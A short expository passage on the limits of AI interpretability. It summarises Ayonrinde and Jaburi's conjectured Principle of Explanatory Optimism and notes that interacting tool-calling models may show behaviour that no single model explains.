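People might not be able to understand the full explanation even if they had it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the optimistic view as a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form says that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given enough time and good tools, and its weak form says that they can understand most of it. The conjecture would be false if networks depended heavily on concepts that nobody could translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that it is true, and they accept that good evidence against the weak form should make researchers consider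 changing direction.

They also point out that a complete explanation of a model may not explain the system that people use. Several models that call tools and exchange messages can produce behaviour that none of them shows alone, much as a flock's movement is hard to predict from a single bird.
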